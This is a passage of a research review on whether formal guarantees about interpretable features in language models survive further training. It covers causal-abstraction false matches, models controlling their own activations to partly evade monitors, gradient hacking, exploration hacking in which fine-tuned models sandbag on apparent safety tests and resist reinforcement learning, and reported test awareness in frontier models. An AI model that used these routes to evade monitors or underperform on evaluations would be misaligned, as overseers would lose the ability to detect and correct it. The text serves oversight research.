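| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
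| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasize drops of 73% for one synonym and 95% for a rewritten sentence, but these match the figures for the worst layer of GPT-2, the most fragile model in the table. However, the search may have missed paraphrases that cause larger drops.

Replacing a word with a synonym may also change what the model does. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, and they attribute part of the instability to the model rather than the SAE. WordNet, which supplied the synonyms, lists them for every sense of a word, so some replacements may well have changed the meaning too. Part of the change in features could therefore accurately reflect a change in the model.

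*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. It uses linear probes on the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to check whether a concept, such as harmfulness or positive sentiment, is still present. When an optimizer chose one token to change, only about 20–30% of the strongest SAE features stayed the same, but the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The activations therefore still contained the concept in nearly the same linear form. The probes covered only one broad concept per dataset, so finer details of the text may still have changed.

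Ordinary synonyms had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced, and on average 66–73% of the strongest features stayed the same. None of these replacements switched on or off the individual features the researchers had selected for having the highest or lowest values on the original text. A guarantee about one strongly active feature may therefore be less sensitive to ordinary rewording than changes in the top 20 suggest. But with optimized changes, the researchers could switch off about 90% of the features they selected for that test.

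One synonym can substantially reduce the overlap within a single model, so the low overlap that Galichin and colleagues found between base and chat models is also less informative.

### Feature maps that can match any algorithm

So far, the features have been fixed in advance. In causal abstraction, researchers instead start with an algorithm they think a network follows and search for a feature map under which the network matches the algorithm.

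For example, suppose a text introduces two people and breaks off just before naming the person to whom one of them gave something, and the model has to supply the other's name. A simple algorithm finds the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. To test whether a model works this way, researchers look for a part of its activation that holds the order. They run the model on two texts, replace that part of the activation from the first text with the same part from the second, and check whether the model's answer changes the way the algorithm's answer would.

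Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test says almost nothing if the feature map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, there is always a map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
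- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

So much freedom makes the test trivial. Suppose the map turns an activation into a pair (v, r), where v is the algorithm's variable and r is everything else. Since every input has its own activation, r can identify the input completely. Replacing v with a different value then creates a pair that no real input produces. The map can turn this pair back into any unused activation, including one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore store the algorithm's answers like a lookup table, whatever the network normally computes.

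In experiments, flexible maps perfectly matched the algorithm for the two names in untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They could also match it, though less accurately, in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task. By contrast, in a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly when the model became good at the task.

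The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names absent from its training data, the match was poor, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches.

For feature guarantees, the danger is greatest when developers choose the feature map to make the guarantee true. If they refit a very flexible map after every update, they may find a perfect match each time, even if the model has stopped using the algorithm or never used it. They can't do this with a map fixed in advance. Mangal and colleagues, for instance, fitted their map to match another model's image vectors, not to satisfy their specifications, and many of the specifications failed.

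### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of this freedom and may exclude little that matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable in a nonlinear form. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false matches.

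Consider a model whose activation has two coordinates. The first, a, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second, b, determines the verb, which is plural if b is positive and singular otherwise. For sentences about one person, b is −1, so the verb is always singular. Now define two new features by the linear map

u = a and w = b − 2a.

A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 1. Replacing u with the value 1 from a sentence about a woman gives b = w + 2u = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing u with −1 in a sentence about a woman gives b = −3 − 2 = −5, so the verb stays singular. Swapping u between men and women therefore has the effect we would expect if the model used plural verbs for women, although it never does. The map has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

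Sutter and colleagues call such a feature a "parasite feature". They found one in Pythia-1b for this invented rule about gender and verbs, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Pure rotations matched the rule much less well, but the paper proves that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

A more realistic example is two-digit addition. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the ones column to the tens column, and an earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that language models do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a feature that seemed to hold this carried one, because swapping it between sums changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still answered 98.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about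 99.1%.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model didn't need the feature, because language models can sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove. Even if a guarantee about such a feature were true, and the feature passed a test that changes its value and checks the output, the model could still do its carrying elsewhere.

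## Whether a model could relocate its own behavior on purpose

In the cases so far, labeled features diverged from behavior because of how gradient descent works or because researchers arranged it. A capable model might also try to cause such a divergence itself. "Obfuscation" would fit that case, but Fel and colleagues avoid the word for gradient descent because they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation".

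If a model relocated its behavior on purpose, the result would depend on the information it had about the monitor. To test for this, researchers could train two copies in the same way and tell only one about the monitor. Gradient descent should be about equally likely to re-encode a concept in either copy, so a concept that moved only in the informed copy would be evidence that the model moved it on purpose.

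A model would need three things to do this:

- It would have to know, or guess, which features people read.
- It would have to change its own activations, or influence how training changes its weights.
- The behavior would have to survive the training.

### Knowing what the monitors read

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in these tests. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

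The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives AISI's figures on test awareness. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Recent models were also better at evading a monitor that saw only their actions.

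Models may not need to write such thoughts down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The math problems didn't test whether models can reason silently about monitors.

Test awareness also shows up in activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's models. A judge then scored whether the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge found this link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's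 behavior, or in which direction.

A model that knows it is being tested may still not know which features a monitor reads. Guessing a feature's direction at random would be useless, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But a model may not need to know the direction. Developers are likely to label obvious concepts, such as harm and deception, and a model that could turn down its own representation of a concept would only have to guess which concept is monitored.

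### How well models control their activations

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can control their own activations when asked. In its Activation Controllability Benchmark, a model copies a neutral sentence while following an instruction such as to think, or not to think, about bread. The researchers tested 25 open-weight models, with 4 to 744 billion parameters, on 50 sentences and 10 concepts.

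To get a concept's direction, they took the activation at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far each copied token's activation extended along that direction. Six measures describe the model's control:

- how much the reading rises when the instruction is to think about the concept
- how far it falls below its normal level when the instruction is not to
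- whether it follows requested intensities from 1 to 4 in order
- whether it rises in the requested part of the sentence
- whether it rises on every type of word
- whether it changes only at a requested layer

The benchmark converts each of the six results to a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is full control. The overall score is S = 2G − 1, where G is the geometric mean of the six converted results, so a model at chance on everything scores 0. The 25 models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, although it is smaller and weaker than most of the others, and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI scored well below the rest.

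No model could restrict its control to a requested layer, and few could push a concept much below its normal level. A model with chance performance on these two measures and full control on the other four would score 2·(0.5²)^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.59, which is close to the best score any model achieved. For three of the measures, though, "full control" is defined as slightly more than the best model achieved, so S is better for comparing models than for judging how much control they have in absolute terms.

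This ability seems to come from ordinary training. In two Olmo models, S rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 after instruction tuning, although no training stage targeted it. But within most families, newer models tended to score lower, so it isn't clear that control will grow with capability.

Kowalski and colleagues also found that instructed control let models partly evade several kinds of activation monitor. The experiments used simple, harmless concepts, and anyone reading the prompts would have seen the instruction. The monitors were not trained to resist evasion, but the researchers did not train the models for control or search for better prompts either, so the scores are a lower limit on what these models could do.

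This kind of control could make a feature guarantee useless without further training. If a model held its reading of harm below the threshold in the guarantee's condition, the guarantee would stay true but require nothing, as it does after an update that lowers the reading. No benchmark result shows that a model can do this with a concept like harm, which may be more spread out and harder to control than a concept like bread.

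### Gradient hacking

A model could relocate a behavior lastingly only by influencing its own weight updates. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, raised this possibility in a footnote about models that pursue a goal of their own and only appear to share the goal of training. Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, developed it into a scenario very close to the question here. Developers have a tool that detects deceptive thinking but can run it only once, after training. A deceptive model with this information might steer its updates so that the final model behaves the same way without the thinking that the tool detects. Hubinger expected that a model could learn enough about its training to do this from research papers in its training data.

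His basic mechanism is a check. The model tests whether its goal has changed, and fails badly if it has, so that any change to the goal raises the loss. A toy example shows how this could work. Let g be the strength of the model's own goal, currently 1, and suppose that ordinary training would reduce g to 0. A check of strength c adds a second term to the loss:

L = ½g² + c·|1 − g|.

Just below g = 1, the slope of L with respect to g is g − c. For c = 2 this is about −1, so gradient descent raises g back toward 1. At exactly g = 1, the check adds nothing to the loss, and no gradient weakens it.

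The objection is that g won't stay at exactly 1. The slope with respect to c is |1 − g|, which is positive whenever g differs from 1, so any deviation weakens the check. Suppose noise keeps g an average of 0.01 away from 1 and the step size is 0.01. Then c falls by 0.0001 per step and reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. Once c drops below 1, the check can no longer hold g in place. As g falls, the deviation grows, and c falls faster.

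Making the check abrupt doesn't help, because gradient descent uses only the local slope and isn't affected by a penalty farther away. If the check has no effect until g drops below 0.8, the slope at g = 1 is 1, and gradient descent lowers g step by step until it crosses the threshold.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the general argument that gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. It therefore weakens the check along with the check's inputs and the connections through which the check does damage. Conjecture considers a lasting gradient hacker probably impossible under idealized gradient descent on data that the model can't influence. Real training departs from this ideal, for example by capping very large gradients, but developers could look for most of these departures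 without understanding the network.

One commenter on Hubinger's post suggested getting around the objection with two checks, either of which can make the model fail on its own. If the checks output a and b, failure is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and its slope with respect to a is 1 − b. When both outputs are 1, that slope is 0, so weakening only one check changes nothing. Another commenter replied that the outputs must rise from 0 to 1 at some point, and that there is a gradient in between. At a = b = 0.5, for instance, the slope is 0.5.

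Attempts to build a gradient hacker have failed so far. A third commenter trained a network to misread one handwritten digit while keeping the gradients on the affected digits at zero, but ordinary fine-tuning corrected the error. The commenter hadn't tried very hard. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* describes a longer group effort that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. The Conjecture post also draws on failed attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand.

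Even a working check would only keep a goal where it is. Relocating the behavior would require updates that build it somewhere else, which Hubinger calls less straightforward.

Kowalski and colleagues mention activation control as a possible route to gradient hacking. For a layer that computes Wh, plain gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW = −η·δhᵀ,

where δ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. The change in how the layer reads a direction u is ΔW·u = −η·δ·(h·u). If a model reduced its activation along u from 3 to 0.3 during training, that example would change the layer's reading of u by only a tenth as much, for the same error signal. This might slow the unlearning of a concept, but it wouldn't by itself move the concept anywhere. Kowalski and colleagues didn't train any models to test it.

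### Keeping a behavior through reinforcement learning

Conjecture's argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs become its training data. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study models that strategically limit what they try during such training. They distinguish this from gradient hacking because it changes the training data rather than the shape of the loss.

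GRPO, the method they used, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, the reward gives no learning signal. If a model answers successfully with probability p, at least one of 16 sampled answers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 56% for p = 0.05 but only 0.16% for p = 0.0001, so a model that almost never shows a skill will rarely be rewarded for it.

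Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to do badly on programming tasks when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. The model then passed about 20% of test cases with the sign and about 65% without it, the same as before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded success left the pass rate with the sign unchanged in a strongly fine-tuned version and raised it in a weakly fine-tuned one. On biology questions, reinforcement learning made a similarly trained model worse when the prompt looked like a test and better when it didn't.

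These models could resist only because researchers had trained them to. When Jang and colleagues only instructed the original model to do badly on the programming tasks, its performance recovered substantially within 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Monitors could also detect the trained resistance, and about 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good solutions restored full performance on those tasks.

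In a separate audit, current frontier models sometimes reasoned about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when it was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models were limited more by a weak tendency to act on such a plan than by an inability to form one.

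### The three requirements together

Frontier models often suspect they are being tested without being specially trained to, but no study covered here shows a model identifying which internal features a monitor reads. Ordinary models can also control their activations, though so far this has been shown only when they are instructed to and only with simple concepts. Implanted behaviors have survived further training in models that researchers built for the purpose, such as those of Jang and colleagues and the earlier sleeper agents.

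No study seems to have shown all three at once, and none of these experiments involved a formal feature guarantee. Kowalski and colleagues never updated a model in response to the activations it controlled. Jang and colleagues did update their models, but the models held back a skill instead of moving it to new directions. A direct test would start from a proved relation, give one of two copies of a model information about the features in that relation, and train both copies with no penalty on those features. If the unwanted behavior persisted in both, the researchers would still have to show that only the informed copy had moved it outside the labeled features.

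## What would keep a guarantee valid through further training

An update can undermine a feature guarantee by making the proved relation false, changing what the labeled features respond to, or letting the output depend on unlabeled directions. Each known remedy addresses only some of these problems.

### Proving the relation again

Developers can rerun the verifier on the updated network to determine whether the relation still holds, however the weights changed. The main obstacle is time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) saves some of that time by reusing the structure of the old proof. Its tool, IVAN, works with branch-and-bound verifiers, which start by computing a bound on the output over the whole scope. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks one ReLU unit and treats the inputs that activate it separately from those that don't,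 which tightens the bounds. Repeating this step produces a tree of cases, and the proof is complete when every final case has a tight enough bound.

A similar tree often still works after a small change to the weights. IVAN therefore starts from the old tree and removes the splits that did little to tighten the bounds. In a small example with four ReLU units, a proof from scratch takes nine bound computations, starting from the old tree's final cases takes five, and starting from the reduced tree takes three. If the starting cases aren't enough to complete the proof, the tool keeps splitting, so a poor starting point makes verification slower but can't produce a false proof.

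Ugare and colleagues tested networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. On the image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a proof from scratch. In the best single case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. When they instead made random changes of 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of 10%, it was slower than starting over on four of five networks. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the change ordinary fine-tuning makes, although they didn't test fine-tuning.

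They also prove how far the last layer can change before the old tree might stop working. Suppose the proof shows that h2 − h1 is at least 0.5 throughout the scope, and the activation entering the last layer is never longer than 10. The vector that computes h2 − h1 from the outputs is (−1, 1), with length √2. The tree still proves the relation if the weight changes, taken together as one long vector, have a length of at most

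0.5/(√2·10) ≈ 0.035.

Changing 10,000 weights by 0.001 each already gives a weight change with a Euclidean length of 0.1. A proof with a large margin therefore stays valid through more training than one with a small margin. However, the theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers.

### Training that preserves the proof

Developers can also make the proof part of the training. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to each verified property. It lists an interval for every neuron, and the intervals at each layer imply those at the next, up to the output. Retraining then has three safeguards:

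- The training data include a few extra inputs from the certificate's scope, with the old network's answers as labels.
- A penalty discourages neurons from leaving their intervals on inputs within the scope.
- If a certificate fails after training, the method tries to prove the property again. If that fails too, it widens some intervals where the property allows and adjusts the biases of the affected neurons.

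The intervals apply to every neuron of the old network, labeled or not. Within its scope, such a certificate therefore also limits unlabeled directions, unlike a relation between two labeled features.

The networks had between 139 and 4,582 neurons. In one experiment, a classifier learned the digits 0 to 4 and then, with extra neurons, 5 to 9. Ordinary retraining on the new digits broke all 25 robustness proofs. Ordinary retraining also broke all 25 proofs for a classifier of CIFAR10 photographs. The new method kept all 50 proofs valid, and so did using only the extra inputs, the lightest safeguard.

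The loss of accuracy was clearer over several rounds. Pham and Sun retrained the CIFAR10 network four times, adding two classes each time and keeping 20% of the old training data. Ordinary retraining ended with 45.8% accuracy and 8 of 25 proofs still valid. The new method kept all 25 proofs valid but ended with 33.8% accuracy. When they did the same with digits and kept no old data, all 25 proofs about images of 0 and 1 remained valid, but accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 fell to 0%. The proofs covered tiny regions around 25 images, so they did not limit how much accuracy the network could lose elsewhere.

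### Sharing proofs between cases

A broad guarantee may require thousands of separate proofs, and an update to the model puts all of them in doubt. Proof sharing reduces the work by storing "templates". A template is a box of activations at a middle layer. The verifier has already proved that the property holds for any activations in the box after they pass through the remaining layers. If all the activations for a new case fall inside the box, the proof for that case can stop there. Templates could also help after an update that changes only the layers before them, because the proof about the later layers remains valid.

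Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine when this saves time. For a network with L layers and a template at layer k, their formula for the speedup comes to

1/(1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of cases that fit inside a template, and the overhead is the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of the normal cost. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and an overhead of 0.1, verification is about 1.56 times as fast if 80% of cases fit. If only 10% fit, it is slightly slower than without templates.

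A template fits few cases when their unstable neurons differ. A neuron is unstable in a case if its input can be either negative or positive, so the verifier can't determine whether ReLU will replace it with zero. A template has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of the cases it covers, and too many of these make it so loose that the verifier can't prove the property for it. Das and colleagues studied networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and found that the potential for sharing varied widely with the data and the training method. Their tool, which decides where to place templates and when to do without them, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

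None of these three studies tested a language model, and the savings, though useful, are far too small to make up for the difference in size. Proving the wrong relation faster also doesn't help, as in the earlier three-feature example, where the relation between h1 and h2 stayed true.

### Refitting the readers

Repeating a proof after further training assumes that its features still mean the same thing. If training may have changed their meaning, developers first have to find where the model now represents the concept. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original monitor may change.

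| Level | Monitor | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe | A concept that the old direction still captures |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Re-encoding in another direction |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A nonlinear form, such as the product code |
| L4 | A new probe at another layer | A concept that later layers have made readable again |
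| L5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Behavior that is visible in the text, whatever happens inside the model |

The levels are most informative when read together. If L1 fails and L2 succeeds, the concept has moved to a new direction. If L2 fails and L3 succeeds, it has become nonlinear. If L1 to L4 all fail, the concept may be gone, but Fel and colleagues don't claim to have listed every possibility. For example, training might spread a concept over several layers or tokens, or store it as a product of more than two features.

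Moving an old probe to another layer can't replace training a new one. When Fel and colleagues penalized harmful answers with gradients through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient also passed through the earlier layers.

L5 avoids this problem but can't be used for every question. A separate model can detect whether a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it, because that dependence is part of the screening model's own computation.

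Refitting also has drawbacks at the lower levels. A new probe requires current examples with reliable labels, and it helps only with concepts that people already know to look for, so nobody would train one for h3 without suspecting that h3 existed. Widening the set of features helps only partly. In BLOCK-EM, penalizing 100 features instead of 20 reduced the return of misalignment but didn't prevent it. A refitted probe is also a different feature map, so developers have to prove the guarantee again with the new features.

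The new probe puts no direct pressure on the weights if developers train it afterwards and use it only to monitor the model. Refitting it inside the training loop can create such pressure, and in the small network from the earlier section, frequent refits led to the product code. Even a probe used only for monitoring can influence the model indirectly if developers keep adjusting the training until the probe's readings look good.

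### Counting the unlabeled part against the bound

Another approach is to limit the effect of the unlabeled part without labeling it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model finds the largest number, and assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

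Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 3 over every other answer, and each of n unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 0.1. The proof can count the answer as correct only if

3 − 0.1·n > 0.

With 20 unexplained parts, a lead of at least 1 remains. With 40, the lead could fall to −1, so the proof can't rule out a wrong answer. If the 40 effects were independent and equally likely to help or hurt, they would typically add up to only about 0.1·√40, or 0.63. The model would then almost always be right, but the proof couldn't show it. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors with no known structure as a main obstacle to short proofs.

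Unlike a guarantee about labeled features, this kind of proof would give a weaker bound if an update moved a behavior into the unexplained part. The limit on that part's effect would have to grow, which would lower the proved accuracy when developers repeated the proof. They might not know what had moved, but they would notice that the explanation no longer supported the old bound. However, harmless unexplained parts weaken the bound too. Even the best dictionaries leave much of a large model unexplained, so the bound would probably be too weak to be useful for large models.

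### Confining an update to what a monitor reads

Developers can also prevent an update from reading unlabeled directions in the first place. Dahlem and Vieira (2026), in *ServeGuard*, propose this for adapters, sets of LoRA matrices that one company may publish for another company's open model. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. The matrix A determines what the adapter reads from the activation, and B determines what it adds to the output. If the monitor computes Mx from an activation x, the publisher builds the adapter so that

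A = CM

for some matrix C. The adapter's effect is then BCMx. If a change to x leaves Mx the same, the adapter's output stays the same too.

For example, if the monitor reads only the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation, then (2, −1, 0) is an allowed row of A because it combines those two readings, but (2, −1, 4) is not because it also uses the third coordinate. Checking this for a real adapter requires only linear algebra, however large the rest of the model is. Dahlem and Vieira add a cryptographic proof that shows A = CM without revealing A. The proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds to produce and less than 0.35 seconds to check.

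They chose construction over detection because ordinary adapters also use unmonitored directions. One monitor in their study reads the queries and keys of a single attention head, which in GPT-2 leaves 640 of 768 dimensions unmonitored. Ordinary adapters and adapters with backdoors overlapped on every measure of activity in that space. So using unlabeled directions is not in itself a sign of a problem, and ordinary fine-tuning may well use them heavily.

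Confinement seems to reduce usefulness only slightly at small scale. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters was tested on two instruction tasks, usefulness recovered to 98–99% under every monitor. Protection varied far more, because the original model can itself read unmonitored directions. The proof shows that the adapter doesn't add to this effect, but only one monitor design reduced what remained to zero.

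Dahlem and Vieira state explicitly that the proof doesn't cover a harmful signal in a direction the monitor doesn't probe, and that it doesn't show that the monitor reads what matters for safety. The proof also doesn't cover behavior that works through the directions the monitor does read, or a server that loads different weights from the certified ones. In the three-feature example, confinement to h1 and h2 would have ruled out the added term 3·h3 but allowed 3·h1, which also makes the model comply with harmful requests. Even so, a check of the update's effect would then have to cover only two features instead of the whole activation.

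The method certifies adapters for one type of weight matrix, the one that determines what information an attention layer passes on. Extending it to full fine-tuning would be harder, because the base model would no longer be a fixed public reference and every changed matrix would need a similar restriction.

### Forcing the computation through concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a design that applies this idea to the whole network. One part of the network turns the input into values for a list of named concepts, such as a bird's wing color, and a second part predicts the answer from those values alone. People can correct a wrong concept value and see how the answer changes.

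If the first part of a model computes labeled concepts from the input, and the second part computes the answer from those concepts alone, a guarantee doesn't have to cover any unlabeled directions between the concepts and the answer. With 18 concepts, a verifier can check the second part over an 18-dimensional box, however large the first part is. If developers freeze the first part and train only the second, the concept values for each input stay the same, so they only have to repeat this small check.

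However, the concept values can carry more information than their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Suppose every picture of a truck should have a value near 1 for "wheels". The first part of the network could output 0.97 for trucks photographed outdoors and 0.95 for trucks photographed indoors. The second part could then compute

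100·(value) − 96,

which is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors. The usual loss for a concept that is present is the negative logarithm of its value, or 0.030 for 0.97 and 0.051 for 0.95. If the two settings are equally common, the extra signal raises the average concept loss by only about 0.01 compared with always using 0.97. Training on the concept loss and the task loss together will accept that increase if the signal reduces the task loss by more.

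A guarantee such as "predict truck implies wheels stronger than ears" would still hold, because the value for wheels is high in both cases. The behavior would have moved into a labeled feature, so counting unlabeled directions would not detect it.

Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 removes this channel and limits 18 concepts to 18 bits in total. But errors in the concept values can still carry information. If a concept detector is wrong on 5% of images, training may shift those errors to images where they help with the task. Rounding also discards real differences of degree, such as the detector's confidence, which can lower accuracy.

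For a language model, the list of concepts is the larger problem. It would have to cover everything the model needs to write useful text, and nobody has such a list. Adding an unlabeled channel beside the concepts would restore the abilities the list leaves out, but training could then move unsafe behavior into that channel, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Proving properties of the output

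A proof about outputs doesn't depend on where a behavior is inside the network. Many standard verification problems have this form. Pham and Sun describe a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that must never choose "no conflict" when its five inputs lie in certain ranges. They also describe a fairness property, which requires that two people who differ only in gender receive the same prediction. Both properties refer only to inputs and outputs, so checking them again after an update would expose a relocated behavior that violated them.

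Such a condition is much harder to write for a chatbot. Harmful requests don't form a box in the space of inputs, and no formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens also allows about 10²⁵⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens. Whether an answer is harmful may depend on earlier messages, who is asking, or what the person will combine it with.

Developers could use a classifier to identify harmful answers and then prove that its score stays low. The classifier would serve the same purpose as the labeled feature, but it would read text instead of activations. The proof would depend on the classifier's accuracy, and training could produce text that the classifier scores wrongly. In the harmfulness experiments, training couldn't change the frozen copy's own activations, but the copy still eventually gave good scores to models that refused too much.

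Some rules for AI agents are easier to state. "Never open this file" can be defined precisely by the commands an agent sends, and it was the rule that mattered in the Countdown game. But developers may not need a proof about the network to enforce such a rule, because they can block access to the file. Output guarantees are therefore most practical for narrow, concrete actions. The hope was that feature guarantees would cover broad concepts, such as deception, that are hard to define by their outputs.

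### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

The remedies so far check or restrict a model, but developers can also try to keep the unwanted behavior from forming. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. Developers can look for these directions with SAEs or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They can do this using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, without any examples of the unwanted behavior.

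They tested it on emergent misalignment from insecure code. Some of the directions they found responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. When they removed such directions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code as intended. Less training didn't explain the difference, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure code. Removing directions that people had chosen for their meaning also worked better than removing random or top-ranked ones.

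In another test, every training example contained a misleading pattern, such as a link between a person's profession and the correct pronoun. On new examples with the pattern reversed, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed in one case that required separating two closely related grammatical concepts, because the researchers had difficulty isolating a direction for each.

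CAFT resembles the linear network with one direction removed, but training rebuilt the missing concept in that network, so CAFT's success needs an explanation. The pressure to rebuild a concept depends on how much the concept helps with the task. A model can probably learn to write insecure code almost as well without a general tendency toward harm, and if so, the pressure to rebuild that tendency is weak. Nanda (2026) argues similarly in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path, so an intervention only has to be harder to get around than the desired alternative is to learn.

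This explanation fits the results but doesn't imply that they will last. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment also fell sharply at first, but it returned with more training. The CAFT paper acknowledges that a model might find ways around the removed directions or learn a different unwanted behavior that nobody anticipated.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

CAFT and the probe penalties of Fel and colleagues both use interpretability tools in training, which some people think developers should never do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called it "the most forbidden technique" in his 2025 post of that name. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tools people use to analyze that method. His reason, which *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* reproduces, is that people use those tools to detect misbehavior,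 and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

The best-known experimental support for this view comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). In it, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalizing signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning could remove the signs without removing the cheating. The result concerns written reasoning rather than activations, but in both cases the training signal and the monitor use the same evidence.

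Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, takes the opposite position. Its aim, described in *Intentional design*, is to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and to change that during training. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), it has announced a private test version of a training platform that can use probes as rewards.

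Nanda defends research on such methods but doesn't claim that developers should already use them on their most advanced models. He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect substitute for what people want, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on activations. Internal signals may also capture things that are hard to specify otherwise, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. He thinks the strongest objection is that developers who train on interpretability tools can no longer use the same tools as an independent test. But he adds that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to serve as that test, and that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

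In February 2026, Nanda listed several questions that only experiments could answer, and Fel and colleagues have since provided evidence on some of them:

- He asked whether developers could still train a working probe after training against a frozen one. In the language models tested, they could, and linear probes were enough.
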